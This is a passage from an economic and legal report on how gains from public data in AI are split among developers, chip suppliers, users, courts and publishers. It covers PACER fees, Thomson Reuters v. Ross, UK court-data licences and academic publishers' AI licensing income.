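The total gain is larger when entry is blocked (375) than when it is allowed (237.5). Entry adds two developers, who spend 200 in fixed costs to repeat the same work. It also gives users five extra subscriptions, each worth 52.5 on average and costing 40 to serve, for a total net benefit of 62.5. That is 137.5 less than the added fixed costs, so the total gain falls by that amount.

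This is a weak argument for keeping newcomers out. The model assumes that all firms sell the same product and never improve it, but a real entrant may serve a neglected language or push older firms to improve. A government that cares mainly about users would also prefer open entry despite the duplication. Still, the result means that the number of developers is a poor measure of success, and that governments could save money by reducing repeated work. For example, if one public body cleaned the court opinions and shared them, five developers would not each have to clean them.

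The effect of a charge also depends on who holds the gain. Suppose the government charges every developer a fixed fee of 125 for public data. If there is only enough computing power for three firms, the government collects their entire gain of 375 and the price stays at 55. With open entry, the fee raises the fixed cost back to 225, two firms leave and the price returns to 55. The government still collects 375, but users lose the 237.5 they had gained. If a supplier has already taken the saving, developers would make a loss if they paid the fee, so the supplier has to lower its own charge or lose customers.

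Unlike a fixed fee, a fee on each subscription directly raises the price. With three firms and no entry, a fee of 4 per subscription raises the price from 55 to 58, so users pay three quarters of the fee. A government that wants to collect rent from developers without raising prices would therefore do better with a fixed fee, at least where the number of firms would not change.

### What developers and suppliers earn

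The best figures on a frontier developer come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October and added results for July to September a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

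Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charge, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra reports that computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the quarter, or 58 cents of every dollar of revenue. That includes training and research as well as serving customers.

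OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to documents shared with investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its revenue is not fully comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

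| Latest quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating result ($ billion) | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% (15% adjusted) |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% (adjusted) |
| NVIDIA | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |

NVIDIA kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products, and 67 cents after research and other operating expenses were also deducted. Its operating income for the quarter was nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of this money did not come from those two developers, because NVIDIA sells to many other customers. Still, the gap is what we would expect if a supplier with market power were taking much of the gain.

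Cloud companies receive large sums too. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on leaked accounts. Microsoft received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Microsoft has to spend part of this money on chips, buildings and electricity, so not all of it is profit. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is both a supplier and a part-owner of the developer.

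Anthropic's short-term rentals of computing power are better evidence of scarcity than any supplier's margin. The company told investors that these rentals cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, a premium developers pay when they cannot get enough capacity in time. NVIDIA's margin is harder to interpret because it also reflects years of design work, and some of it would exist without language models.

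Suppliers have secured much of their future income as well. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examined seven large contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount. If AI sales disappoint, Anthropic still has to pay its suppliers as long as it stays solvent, and its shareholders take the first losses.

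### What users gain

Consumer surplus does not appear in company accounts, so economists have to ask people about it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used online choice experiments with representative samples of American adults to estimate how much people would have to be paid to give up chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026.

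The survey offers people different amounts, such as $10, $100 or $200, to give up access to all generative AI tools from the next morning. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the smallest payment someone would accept measures consumer surplus because it already accounts for the money they would save by no longer paying for a chatbot.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* gives a total value of $172 billion a year, based on an average of $124.50 a month for each of 115 million adult users. The total was $116 billion in July 2025. The 27% rise in average value would have produced about half of the increase even if the number of users had not changed.

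These totals depend heavily on a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user valued them at $11.40 a month in March 2026, so half would have given them up for that amount or less. If every user valued them at the median, the total would be about $16 billion. The average is the right measure for a national total because it counts people who gain a lot, but a few very high answers can raise it. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which may raise the estimate. The survey covers only the United States, so it doesn't measure how the gains are spread between countries.

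Collis and Brynjolfsson, in an earlier estimate quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put American consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion in 2024. That was about 14 times the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned from generative AI in the United States that year. The ratio is out of date because Anthropic's quarterly revenue alone grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, far faster than estimated surplus. A current comparison is difficult because the companies publish worldwide sales, much of them to businesses, while the survey measures what American adults gain.

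History also suggests that users receive most of the benefit from new technology. Collis, in a slide presentation, cites a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that 97% of the gains from innovation in the twentieth century went to consumers and 3% to firms. The figure is an average over many industries and decades, during which competitors had time to copy inventions and patents expired. Users may receive a smaller share of the gains from frontier AI if the cost of computing power limits the number of competitors.

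Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A business customer, such as a law firm that finishes research sooner, may keep the saving, or competition may force it to charge clients less. The saving may also be small. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Consumer surveys and complaints from businesses can both be accurate, because a tool may be worth a lot to someone writing a difficult letter but save an employer little.

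### Price cuts and open-weight models

Competition passes gains to users only if it lowers prices or improves the product. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or roughly 3.5% of the quarter's revenue. Dina notes that OpenAI also cut prices aggressively. Both companies still sold much more than before, so customers paid less per unit but spent more in total.

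Open-weight models, such as the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the unlearning experiment, should add to this pressure. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Many cloud companies can offer the same model, and competition among them pushes its price towards the cost of the computing power. A developer that keeps its parameters secret can then charge a premium only for what its model does better, which may be very little for routine work such as summarising a planning document.

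Open-weight models come close to open entry, because a firm can sell access to one without paying to train it. They also spread the benefit of public data to users who never deal with a frontier developer. But the models need chips to run, so NVIDIA and the cloud companies can earn money from them too. It is unclear from the published price cuts how much of the pressure came from open-weight models and how much from rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Falling costs and more efficient models would also have lowered prices somewhat.

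### Can a company that loses money be gaining?

OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so it has captured no current profit from public data, and a tax on its profits would raise nothing today. Investors cover the losses, and their money goes to suppliers, employees and users who pay less than the service costs.

Current profit leaves out future gains, but a company's share price reflects the profits investors expect over its lifetime. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If investors want a 10% annual return and expect no profit growth, the company has to earn $150 billion a year to justify that value, more than twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. If they expect profits to grow 5% a year, profits can start at $75 billion a year.

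Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, despite an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, as Tully explains. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value along with Anthropic's shares, and accounting rules treated the increase as a cost to the company, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The investors who held the notes gained from that increase.

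Most of the shareholders' gain still exists only on paper. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the sale to raise money for its plans. Existing shareholders sold the other 24 million or so, for about $2 billion. Expectations can also change quickly. Three weeks before the sale, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Tully had reported an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

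A valuation can make founders, employees and early investors rich long before a company earns a lasting profit, and it can collapse if the profit never comes. For this reason, some proposals would give the public shares in AI companies instead of taxing their current profits. But gains from public data are as hard to isolate in a valuation as in a profit, because a valuation covers everything the company owns and is expected to do.

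### How much of this comes from public data

Investors are probably paying little for Anthropic's access to published court opinions, because its competitors have the same access. They are paying for assets that rivals lack, such as experienced staff, secret training methods, contracts for computing power and a large customer base. Public data may still raise the value of all frontier developers together if computing power keeps their number small, as in the case where three firms shared 375, but nobody can measure that effect from a share price.

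Profits are an equally poor guide to the data's value. In the worked example with open entry, developers made zero profit both before and after the data became free, although users gained 237.5. An auditor who looked only at the developers' accounts would conclude that the data was worthless. If the supplier had taken the saving, the extra profit of 375 would have gone to a chip company that may never have handled the public data.

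Dividing the gains by share of the training text gives nearly meaningless figures. Government documents from the Common Corpus would make up 1.1% to 2.9% of a recent large training corpus, and the same percentages of $172 billion are roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year. But official documents may contribute almost nothing when people use chatbots for coding, school essays or personal advice, and a great deal when they ask about government benefits. The gain also depends on computing power and research, without which the text would be of little use to chatbot users.

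A proper estimate would compare the present market with one in which the public data was missing, either for one developer or for all of them. If one developer alone lost the data, it would fall behind its rivals, and its loss would indicate how much it would pay to keep access. If every developer lost the data, none would fall behind, but users would face higher prices or worse answers. Users' loss could be much larger than the amount any single developer would pay, or smaller if other texts held the same facts.

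Economists can make such comparisons where public data reached some places or firms earlier than others, as they have done with Landsat satellite images and gold exploration. Training text offers few such opportunities, because developers generally had access to the same public websites at the same time. Retrieval may offer more. If a court archive connects to one chatbot before another, or starts limiting free requests on a known date, researchers could compare how accurately the chatbots answer legal questions, what customers pay, and how much people without lawyers use the service.

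## Court records

American court opinions have no copyright and are free to read, but the federal courts charge for the other documents in a case, legal publishers sell summaries and search tools, and AI companies sell answers that may draw on all of these. In England and Wales, anyone may republish a judgment for profit, but analysing judgments in bulk requires a licence, which the state uses to protect privacy and the courts rather than to raise money.

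### What PACER charges

In a federal lawsuit, the judge writes orders and opinions, and the parties file complaints, motions and evidence. The courts put these documents on PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), their online records system. Opinions are free there, but search results and most filings cost 10 cents a page.

The price of court records will rise from 10 to 12 cents a page on 1 January 2027 and stay there for five years, according to U.S. Courts' *Temporary Fee Increase Effective January 1, 2027* (2026). Users will pay nothing if their charges for a quarter are $40 or less, up from $30 now. This raises the free allowance from 300 pages to 333, so occasional readers will be slightly better off. Law firms, newspapers and data companies that use more will pay the full 20% increase.

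The courts say the money will help pay for a new system for filing and reading documents. Eslinger (2026) reports in *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades* that the system could cost $800 million. Patrice (2020), in *Appeals Court Confirms What You Already Knew*, put the cost of operating PACER at $100 million. If fees still bring in about that much each year and usage doesn't change, the increase will raise roughly $20 million a year. Over five years, that would cover an eighth of the upgrade's possible cost.

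PACER charges far more for a copy of a filing than the copy costs to supply, which is almost nothing. Techdirt's *The Courts’ Solution To Overpriced Court Records* argues that the law allowed the courts to spend the fees only on PACER, but that they collected much more than it cost and spent the surplus on other things. A federal appeals court agreed in 2020 that the judiciary had misspent some of the money. During the lawsuit, the courts doubled the fees a user could run up each quarter without being charged to $30, which ended charges for about 75% of users.

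A bill before Congress, the Open Courts Act of 2026, would replace PACER and abolish its fees. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports the bill because the fees keep people on low incomes from seeing what public servants do (Mullin, 2026, *Court Records Should Be Free*). Taxpayers would have to cover the lost revenue. Whoever downloads the most would save the most, and that could well be a data company or an AI developer.

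### How RECAP makes paid copies free

Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the CourtListener archive, offers a browser extension called RECAP. When someone with the extension buys a document on PACER, RECAP adds a copy to a public archive. Other RECAP users who later look for the document on PACER see a link to the free copy. At the new price, the first reader may pay $2.40 for a 20-page motion that later readers can get for free.

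The archive grows when people buy court records, so it is probably most complete for cases that interest people who can pay. A developer that trains a model on it gets more documents about prominent business disputes than about ordinary claims.

The courts have tried to limit this sharing. They waive fees for some users, such as academic researchers, on condition that those users do not share the documents. Above the Law's *Nonprofit Forced To Delete Thousands Of Court Documents* (2022) describes how Free Law Project had to remove documents that came from a user with a waiver.

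Running the archive also costs money. More than 400 people sign up for CourtListener every day, but only a tiny percentage donate, according to Free Law Project's *FLP Insider* (2026).

| Step | Who pays | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| A judge writes an opinion | Taxpayers | Judges and court staff, as salaries |
| PACER supplies a filing | Users above the free allowance | The federal courts |
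| CourtListener republishes it | Donors, members and commercial customers | Free Law Project |
| A publisher adds summaries and search tools | Law firms and other subscribers | Publishers such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis |
| A developer trains a model on it or retrieves it | Users and investors | Developers and their suppliers of computing power |

### What legal publishers add

The early United States had few official publishers of court decisions, so private companies printed them. One of these companies, West Publishing, is now part of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Thomson Reuters claims copyright in its headnotes and in the Key Number System, an index that sorts points of law by topic, but not in the opinions on Westlaw.

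Westlaw's editors write a headnote for each important point in an opinion, in 800 characters or fewer where possible. They generally follow the court's language but must add enough context for someone who has not read the opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises, so a lawyer can find that passage without reading the whole opinion.

Publishers also benefit from the way lawyers cite cases. A traditional citation gives the volume and page of a printed book, so it can't exist until someone prints the book. A court can instead number its own decisions and paragraphs, which produces a neutral citation that works with any copy. About 20 states do this, according to *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026). Fix the Court (2026), which campaigns for more open courts, says the Open Courts Act would require neutral citations in federal courts, so readers would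 no longer need a Westlaw account to look up some of the rulings judges cite.

Companies can make a lot of money from tools built on free court opinions. In June 2023, Thomson Reuters agreed to pay $650 million for Casetext, a start-up that combined a library of case law with OpenAI's GPT-4 model to answer lawyers' questions. The price also covered Casetext's software, staff and customers, and any competitor could have obtained the same opinions.

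### How Ross used Westlaw's headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned whether a competitor could train an AI system on headnotes without permission. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering a competition run by IBM. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain English instead of constructing keyword searches. Ross had about ten million opinions to draw answers from, but it also needed examples of questions with good and bad answers to train its software.

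Thomson Reuters refused to sell Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Ross then hired LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes.

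Suppose a headnote states that a tenant may withhold rent if the landlord refuses to make essential repairs. A writer could turn it into the question "May a tenant withhold rent if the landlord refuses to make essential repairs?" The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore gained from the editors' wording and from their work matching each point of law to a passage.

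Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the following year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left the main questions to a jury. He changed his mind days before the trial was due to start, as ROSS Intelligence (2025) complained in its request for an appeal. In February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters had claimed 21,787, and the judge left the rest for trial, according to the ABA Journal.

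Ross's expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that the writers had copied 2,243 of those headnotes. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling. This was the first US appeals court decision on whether training an AI system was fair use, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

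### Why the headnotes have copyright

US copyright law requires only a small amount of creativity. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the appeals court that the headnotes met this standard. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that editors had to choose which point of law to describe, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to word the result. The court did not decide whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats a judge's exact words, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did so.

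Several competing legal platforms supported Ross in the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025). They argued that individual headnotes were not original and that the merger doctrine ruled out copyright in any case. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The merger doctrine denies copyright to the words when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because owning the words would then amount to owning the idea.

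Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work to reach a wide audience, also supported Ross. Its response to the ruling, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did "a disservice to fair use".

The merger argument has some force, because an editor who must state a rule accurately in 800 characters has limited freedom. Changing "may" to "must" could make the headnote wrong. But the 2,243 headnotes differed significantly from the opinions they summarised, so each point could be made in at least two ways. The argument would be stronger for headnotes that stay closer to the judge's words, which may be true of many still awaiting trial.

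### Why the use was not fair

Fair use allows some copying without permission. US courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it serves a substantially different purpose.

Ross argued that it never showed the headnotes to customers, who saw only quotations from public court opinions. The appeals court accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use. But it called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

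The court also rejected a comparison with software cases in which companies had to copy code to make programs work together. Brinsa (2026) quotes the court in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Ross could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had.

The factual nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross. Ross estimated that it had taken 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and the 2,243 at issue in the appeal were about 0.008%, but these small shares did not help its case. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had no need to copy any of them. It also found harm to the market because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

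Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had called the trial judge's similar conclusion puzzling, since the judge accepted that Ross's system did not reproduce the headnotes. The disagreement is about whether the purpose is what Ross did with the text or what the finished product does. Teaching software to recognise a good answer is very different from showing a summary to a lawyer, but Ross and Westlaw had the same purpose if the finished product is what counts. Ross's lawyer conceded during the appeal that the products were the same to a user "at some level", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*.

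The Third Circuit does not always side with the copyright owner when a private text is closely connected to public law. In April 2026 it refused to stop UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, from using copyrighted technical standards. Robertson (2026) reports in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* that the court found this use transformative. Ross relied heavily on that decision but lost.

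### What the ruling means for generative AI

The appeals court stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it found existing passages and wrote nothing new. Thomson Reuters had made the same point in its brief, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The ruling therefore does not decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic may train a chatbot on copyrighted text.

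Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in the pending cases. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) nine days after the decision. The concern is most plausible for a developer that copies headnotes to build a legal research assistant, since that product would compete with Westlaw. A developer that collects a few headnotes while crawling the whole web and sells a general-purpose chatbot has a better argument that its purpose is different.

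### What publishers gain from the ruling

The ruling lets Thomson Reuters keep the gains from using its headnotes in AI. The company has trained its own search tool, WestSearch Plus, on them, and it can refuse to license them to a competitor. The courts whose opinions the headnotes summarise receive none of these gains, although they also did not pay the editors who wrote the headnotes.

A competitor can write its own questions from free opinions, which limits what it would pay to license headnotes. If Ross could have hired lawyers to write 25,000 original questions at $20 each, it would have paid at most $500,000 for a licence, plus whatever finishing sooner was worth to it. Language models can now draft such questions much more cheaply, though someone has to check them. Headnotes may therefore lose much of their value as training data while remaining valuable to lawyers.

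The length of the lawsuit may have mattered as much as the result. Ross closed five years before the appeals court ruled. A start-up that can't pay lawyers for that long may avoid any use that a large publisher might challenge, even one a court would eventually allow. A frontier developer with billions in revenue has the money to take that risk.

### Scanning books and removing the headnotes

Free Law Project is trying to build a complete collection of opinions without the publishers' additions. It has about 200 programs that copy new decisions from court websites, but those copies usually lack the page numbers that lawyers need for citations. It therefore buys or borrows the printed volumes and scans them, starting with books published since 2018, when Harvard's scanning ended.

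The scanned pages include headnotes and other editorial material. A program called Blackletter uses machine learning to find and remove it, a job people previously did by hand. Other software then turns the images into text. Free Law Project had scanned over 200,000 pages by April 2026, and Palin estimated that nearly two million still needed good scans.

Donors and members pay for much of this work, but commercial developers can use the text through CourtListener's bulk files and API. The *Ross* ruling makes these copies more valuable because Free Law Project has already removed the headnotes. A developer that scanned the same books itself would have to remove them or risk a lawsuit.

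Free Law Project's connections to chatbots distribute money in a similar way. It connected CourtListener to Claude in May 2026 and launched a plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for businesses, on 17 September. *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT* (Dahlberg, 2026) explains that users can search opinions and federal filings, check citations in an opponent's brief and set alerts for new cases. Each result links to the original document.

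A law firm pays OpenAI for ChatGPT Enterprise and may also pay Free Law Project for a membership if it needs more searches. Dahlberg mentions no payment from OpenAI for the plugin, although Free Law Project lists OpenAI among its consulting clients and collaborators. Free Law Project gains new users and potential members, while OpenAI gets a more useful product. The courts save nothing, and they earn nothing unless someone buys a new document from PACER, which RECAP then adds to the archive.

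### Licences in England and Wales

In England and Wales, The National Archives publishes judgments on its Find Case Law website. Its *Open Justice Licence v2.0* allows free commercial re-use, with conditions. Re-users must name the source, use the current version and take down any judgment that The National Archives withdraws. They must also respect the dignity of the courts and do nothing that endangers the administration of justice.

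Companies need the separate licence for computational analysis to train AI on judgments or to index them for a search engine. Search companies without it can't index the judgments, so searching online for a neighbour's name is less likely to bring up an old court case.

Applying is free, and most applicants receive a transactional licence, which lasts five years. If the proposed use is riskier but still fits the Ministry of Justice's principles, The National Archives grants a one-year research licence instead. It terminated one of its 34 transactional licences, and three of its six research licences expired. It refused one application, about 2% of the total, but that figure excludes people who decided not to apply.

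The licence holders' public statements show who hopes to profit. Blue J sells answers on tax law to accountants and lawyers, Wordsmith AI automates work for companies' legal departments, and Leya builds research tools for law firms. A few licence holders aim to serve people without lawyers. Faqtor, for example, planned a free service that answers questions about British law. None of the statements mentions paying the courts for the data.

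The National Archives keeps a register of licences, contacts holders when their licences are about to expire and emails them when a court withdraws a judgment. This works well for companies that retrieve judgments from a database, because they can delete the file, but removing one document from a trained model is difficult. If the developer has published the model's parameters, other people may already have copies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, for example, said it would use the judgments to train small models that it would release openly.

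A separate licence covers information about hearings, such as lists of cases due in court. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts, launched it on 15 July 2026. HMCTS (2026) says it designed the licence with the Ministry of Justice, The National Archives and the judiciary. Approved holders receive raw data from the agency's online hearings service for computational analysis. The launch followed a dispute over a company that had received similar data under an earlier agreement.

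### The Courtsdesk dispute

Courtsdesk supplied journalists with information about court hearings under a pilot agreement with HMCTS. In November 2025, HMCTS told the company it was ending the arrangement because of data protection concerns. In February 2026, MPs asked the government why it couldn't resolve those concerns without making Courtsdesk delete its archive, and how the deletion would affect open justice.

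The courts minister, Sarah Sackman, replied on 27 February. In *Law Reporting* (Sackman, 2026), she said Courtsdesk had agreed not to give data to another company without notifying HMCTS or getting its permission. She said it had nevertheless given an AI company data that included the full names, addresses and dates of birth of people involved in criminal cases. In a second answer, she said Courtsdesk had also broken a promise to keep data for no more than six months.

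Sackman denied that anyone had deleted the archive. She also said it was a historical database of court listings, not an archive of court records. Anyone could still ask the relevant court for its records. The ministry was a party to the dispute, so its account deserves some caution, but the alleged breaches are specific.

Her answer about court records does not fully meet the critics' objection. A journalist can request a file only after learning that the case exists, and old listings are one way to find out. The listings could also show how often a court postpones trials or what kinds of cases it hears, which would be hard to learn from individual files.

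Sackman met Courtsdesk's chief executive and said the service might resume if the company could show that it would protect the data. The ministry also promised to add magistrates' and Crown Court lists to its own hearings website by the end of March, and began talking to other possible providers about a new licensing system. Sackman said Courtsdesk would be free to apply. The Open Justice Licence followed in July and lets re-users keep hearings data for up to two years, four times as long as Courtsdesk had agreed to.

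### Privacy and open justice

Open justice is the principle that the public should be able to see what courts do. It supports free access to court decisions, even if AI companies make money from that access, because people can't judge whether courts are fair without reading their decisions. It also supports computational analysis, since a researcher comparing criminal sentences across thousands of cases can't read them one at a time.

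The case for controlling bulk copying of court records is that it can change how the records affect the people named in them. Someone sitting in a courtroom hears about one defendant, but a company with every listing can build a permanent database in which an employer or landlord could search for anyone by name, including people a jury later acquitted. US court files raise the same problem.

Licensing does not remove this risk. Liga Zakon, a licensed company, said its product would show users when the same person appeared in different judgments. The National Archives may have had good reasons to approve this, such as helping businesses check whom they are dealing with. But the approval shows that the system permits some searches by name and relies on conditions to prevent abuse.

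Control also gives the state power over people who study its courts. Requiring re-users to respect the dignity of the courts could discourage someone from publishing an analysis that embarrasses judges, even if no official ever enforces the requirement. It is reassuring that there has been only one refusal, but rejecting a critic would matter more than many routine approvals.

Charging would be a poor way to protect privacy. A fee of 12 cents a page may deter a curious neighbour, but a company that sells background checks can pass the cost on to its customers. Limiting how long companies keep data, requiring them to delete withdrawn judgments and removing home addresses would address the risk more directly. These measures can also apply mainly to the records that need them, since a judgment about corporate tax raises far fewer privacy concerns than a list of people facing criminal charges.

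## Publicly funded research and library collections

Academic publishers earn millions of dollars a year by licensing research to AI developers, including work that taxpayers funded. The terms they have disclosed give no share to the agencies that paid for the research. An open licence lets developers use the work without paying anyone, including the publisher. DeepMind built its AI system AlphaFold on a free public archive of protein structures, gave the early results away and restricted later versions. Libraries hold millions of out-of-copyright books, and AI companies have begun helping to pay for turning them into usable text.

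### How a grant leads to licence income

Suppose a public agency pays for the staff and equipment in a university study of kidney disease, and the researchers write an article about their results. Other academics review it, usually without pay. A subscription journal then asks the authors to transfer the copyright or grant an exclusive licence, and sells access to libraries, many of which also run on public money. Later, the publisher sells an AI developer a bulk licence covering the article and thousands of others. Delta Think's *How Much Content Can AI Legally Exploit?* explains that a publisher holding the copyright can do this even if the authors object.

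The publisher contributes by organising the review and keeping clean, well-labelled files. The *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker*, a record of these deals compiled by the nonprofit research group Ithaka S+R, describes what developers buy as "easy, reliable, and legal access". Legal access may account for much of the price, since a developer that already had the books would be paying mainly to avoid a lawsuit. The head of Johns Hopkins University's press told authors that large developers might already have its books from pirate sites, and that a contract was the best way to manage the risk, according to The Baltimore Banner.

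### What Taylor & Francis and Wiley have earned

Taylor & Francis, which owns the Routledge imprint, belongs to the British company Informa. Its best-known AI deal gives Microsoft data access from 2024 to 2027, according to Benzinga's *Microsoft Signs $10M Deal With UK-Based Exhibitions Company To Boost AI Capabilities*. That deal was worth about $10 million in its first year, and other deals followed. Informa (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis earned more than $75 million from one-off data agreements in 2024, about 8% of its revenue.

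The income then fell. Taylor & Francis's underlying sales grew by 3.6% in 2025 excluding one-off data contracts, but shrank by 2.1% including them. Those rates imply that the contracts brought in very roughly £20 million to £25 million, down from nearly £60 million. The division's adjusted operating margin was 36.6% in both years, so it remained very profitable with much less AI money.

An executive told investors that Informa was in its third year of finding such agreements, though any one of them might not be repeated. Informa seems to have made fewer in the first half of 2026. Its underlying revenue grew by 6.8% without the agreements, but by only 5.1% when the previous year's agreements are included in the comparison, according to InPublishing's *Informa publishes half year results* (2026).

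AI revenue at Wiley, an American publisher whose financial year ends in April, rose from $23 million in fiscal 2024 to $40 million in 2025 and $49 million in 2026, when it made up about 3% of the company's revenue. Wiley's *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026) puts the total so far at over $110 million.

Wiley's income is also uneven. It earned $29 million of the $49 million in a single quarter, from May to July 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). In the same quarter of 2026 it earned $14 million, according to Hershberger's *Fewer AI Licenses Drive Wiley to a Soft Quarter* (2026). We would expect large one-off payments when a developer needs only one copy of a file for training.

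Wiley is trying to replace these payments with subscriptions. MarketBeat reports that Wiley's recurring AI revenue grew from about $1 million to $8 million in a year, and that 19 companies, including seven of the ten largest drug companies, now subscribe to its "knowledge feeds". These customers need new research as it comes out, so Wiley can keep charging them.

Most of the early deals were for books. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) quoted a Wiley executive who said demand for journals was only emerging, and The New Publishing Standard reported that the licences typically covered titles at least three years old. The balance seems to have shifted towards journals since then. In fiscal 2026, AI licensing revenue fell in Wiley's learning division, which sells books and teaching material, but contributed to growth in its research division, which publishes journals. If this shift continues, more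 of the licence income will come from work that public grants paid for.

### What authors receive

In *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships* (West, 2026), a law article on academic publishing, Agnes Gambill West writes that publishers are signing lucrative licensing deals "without paying authors". But Taylor & Francis' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for academic research* promises authors royalties in line with their contracts, and Boston College Law Library notes that every publisher to announce a deal has made a similar promise.

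Both accounts can be true. Journals do not normally pay royalties, so a publisher can follow a scientist's contract exactly and pay the scientist nothing. This may also explain some of the complaints in The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*, where academics said that nobody had told them about the Microsoft deal or offered them extra payment.

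Terms for books vary more:

| Publisher | Can authors refuse? | What authors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis | Authors said they had no opt-out from the Microsoft deal | Royalties under existing contracts |
| Wiley | No | Payment under existing contracts |
| Cambridge University Press | Yes, it needs their consent | 20% of net revenue, divided among titles |
| Bloomsbury | Yes, it needs their consent | 20% royalty |
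| Johns Hopkins University Press | Yes, by opting out before a deadline | Royalties, estimated at under $100 a title for each licence |

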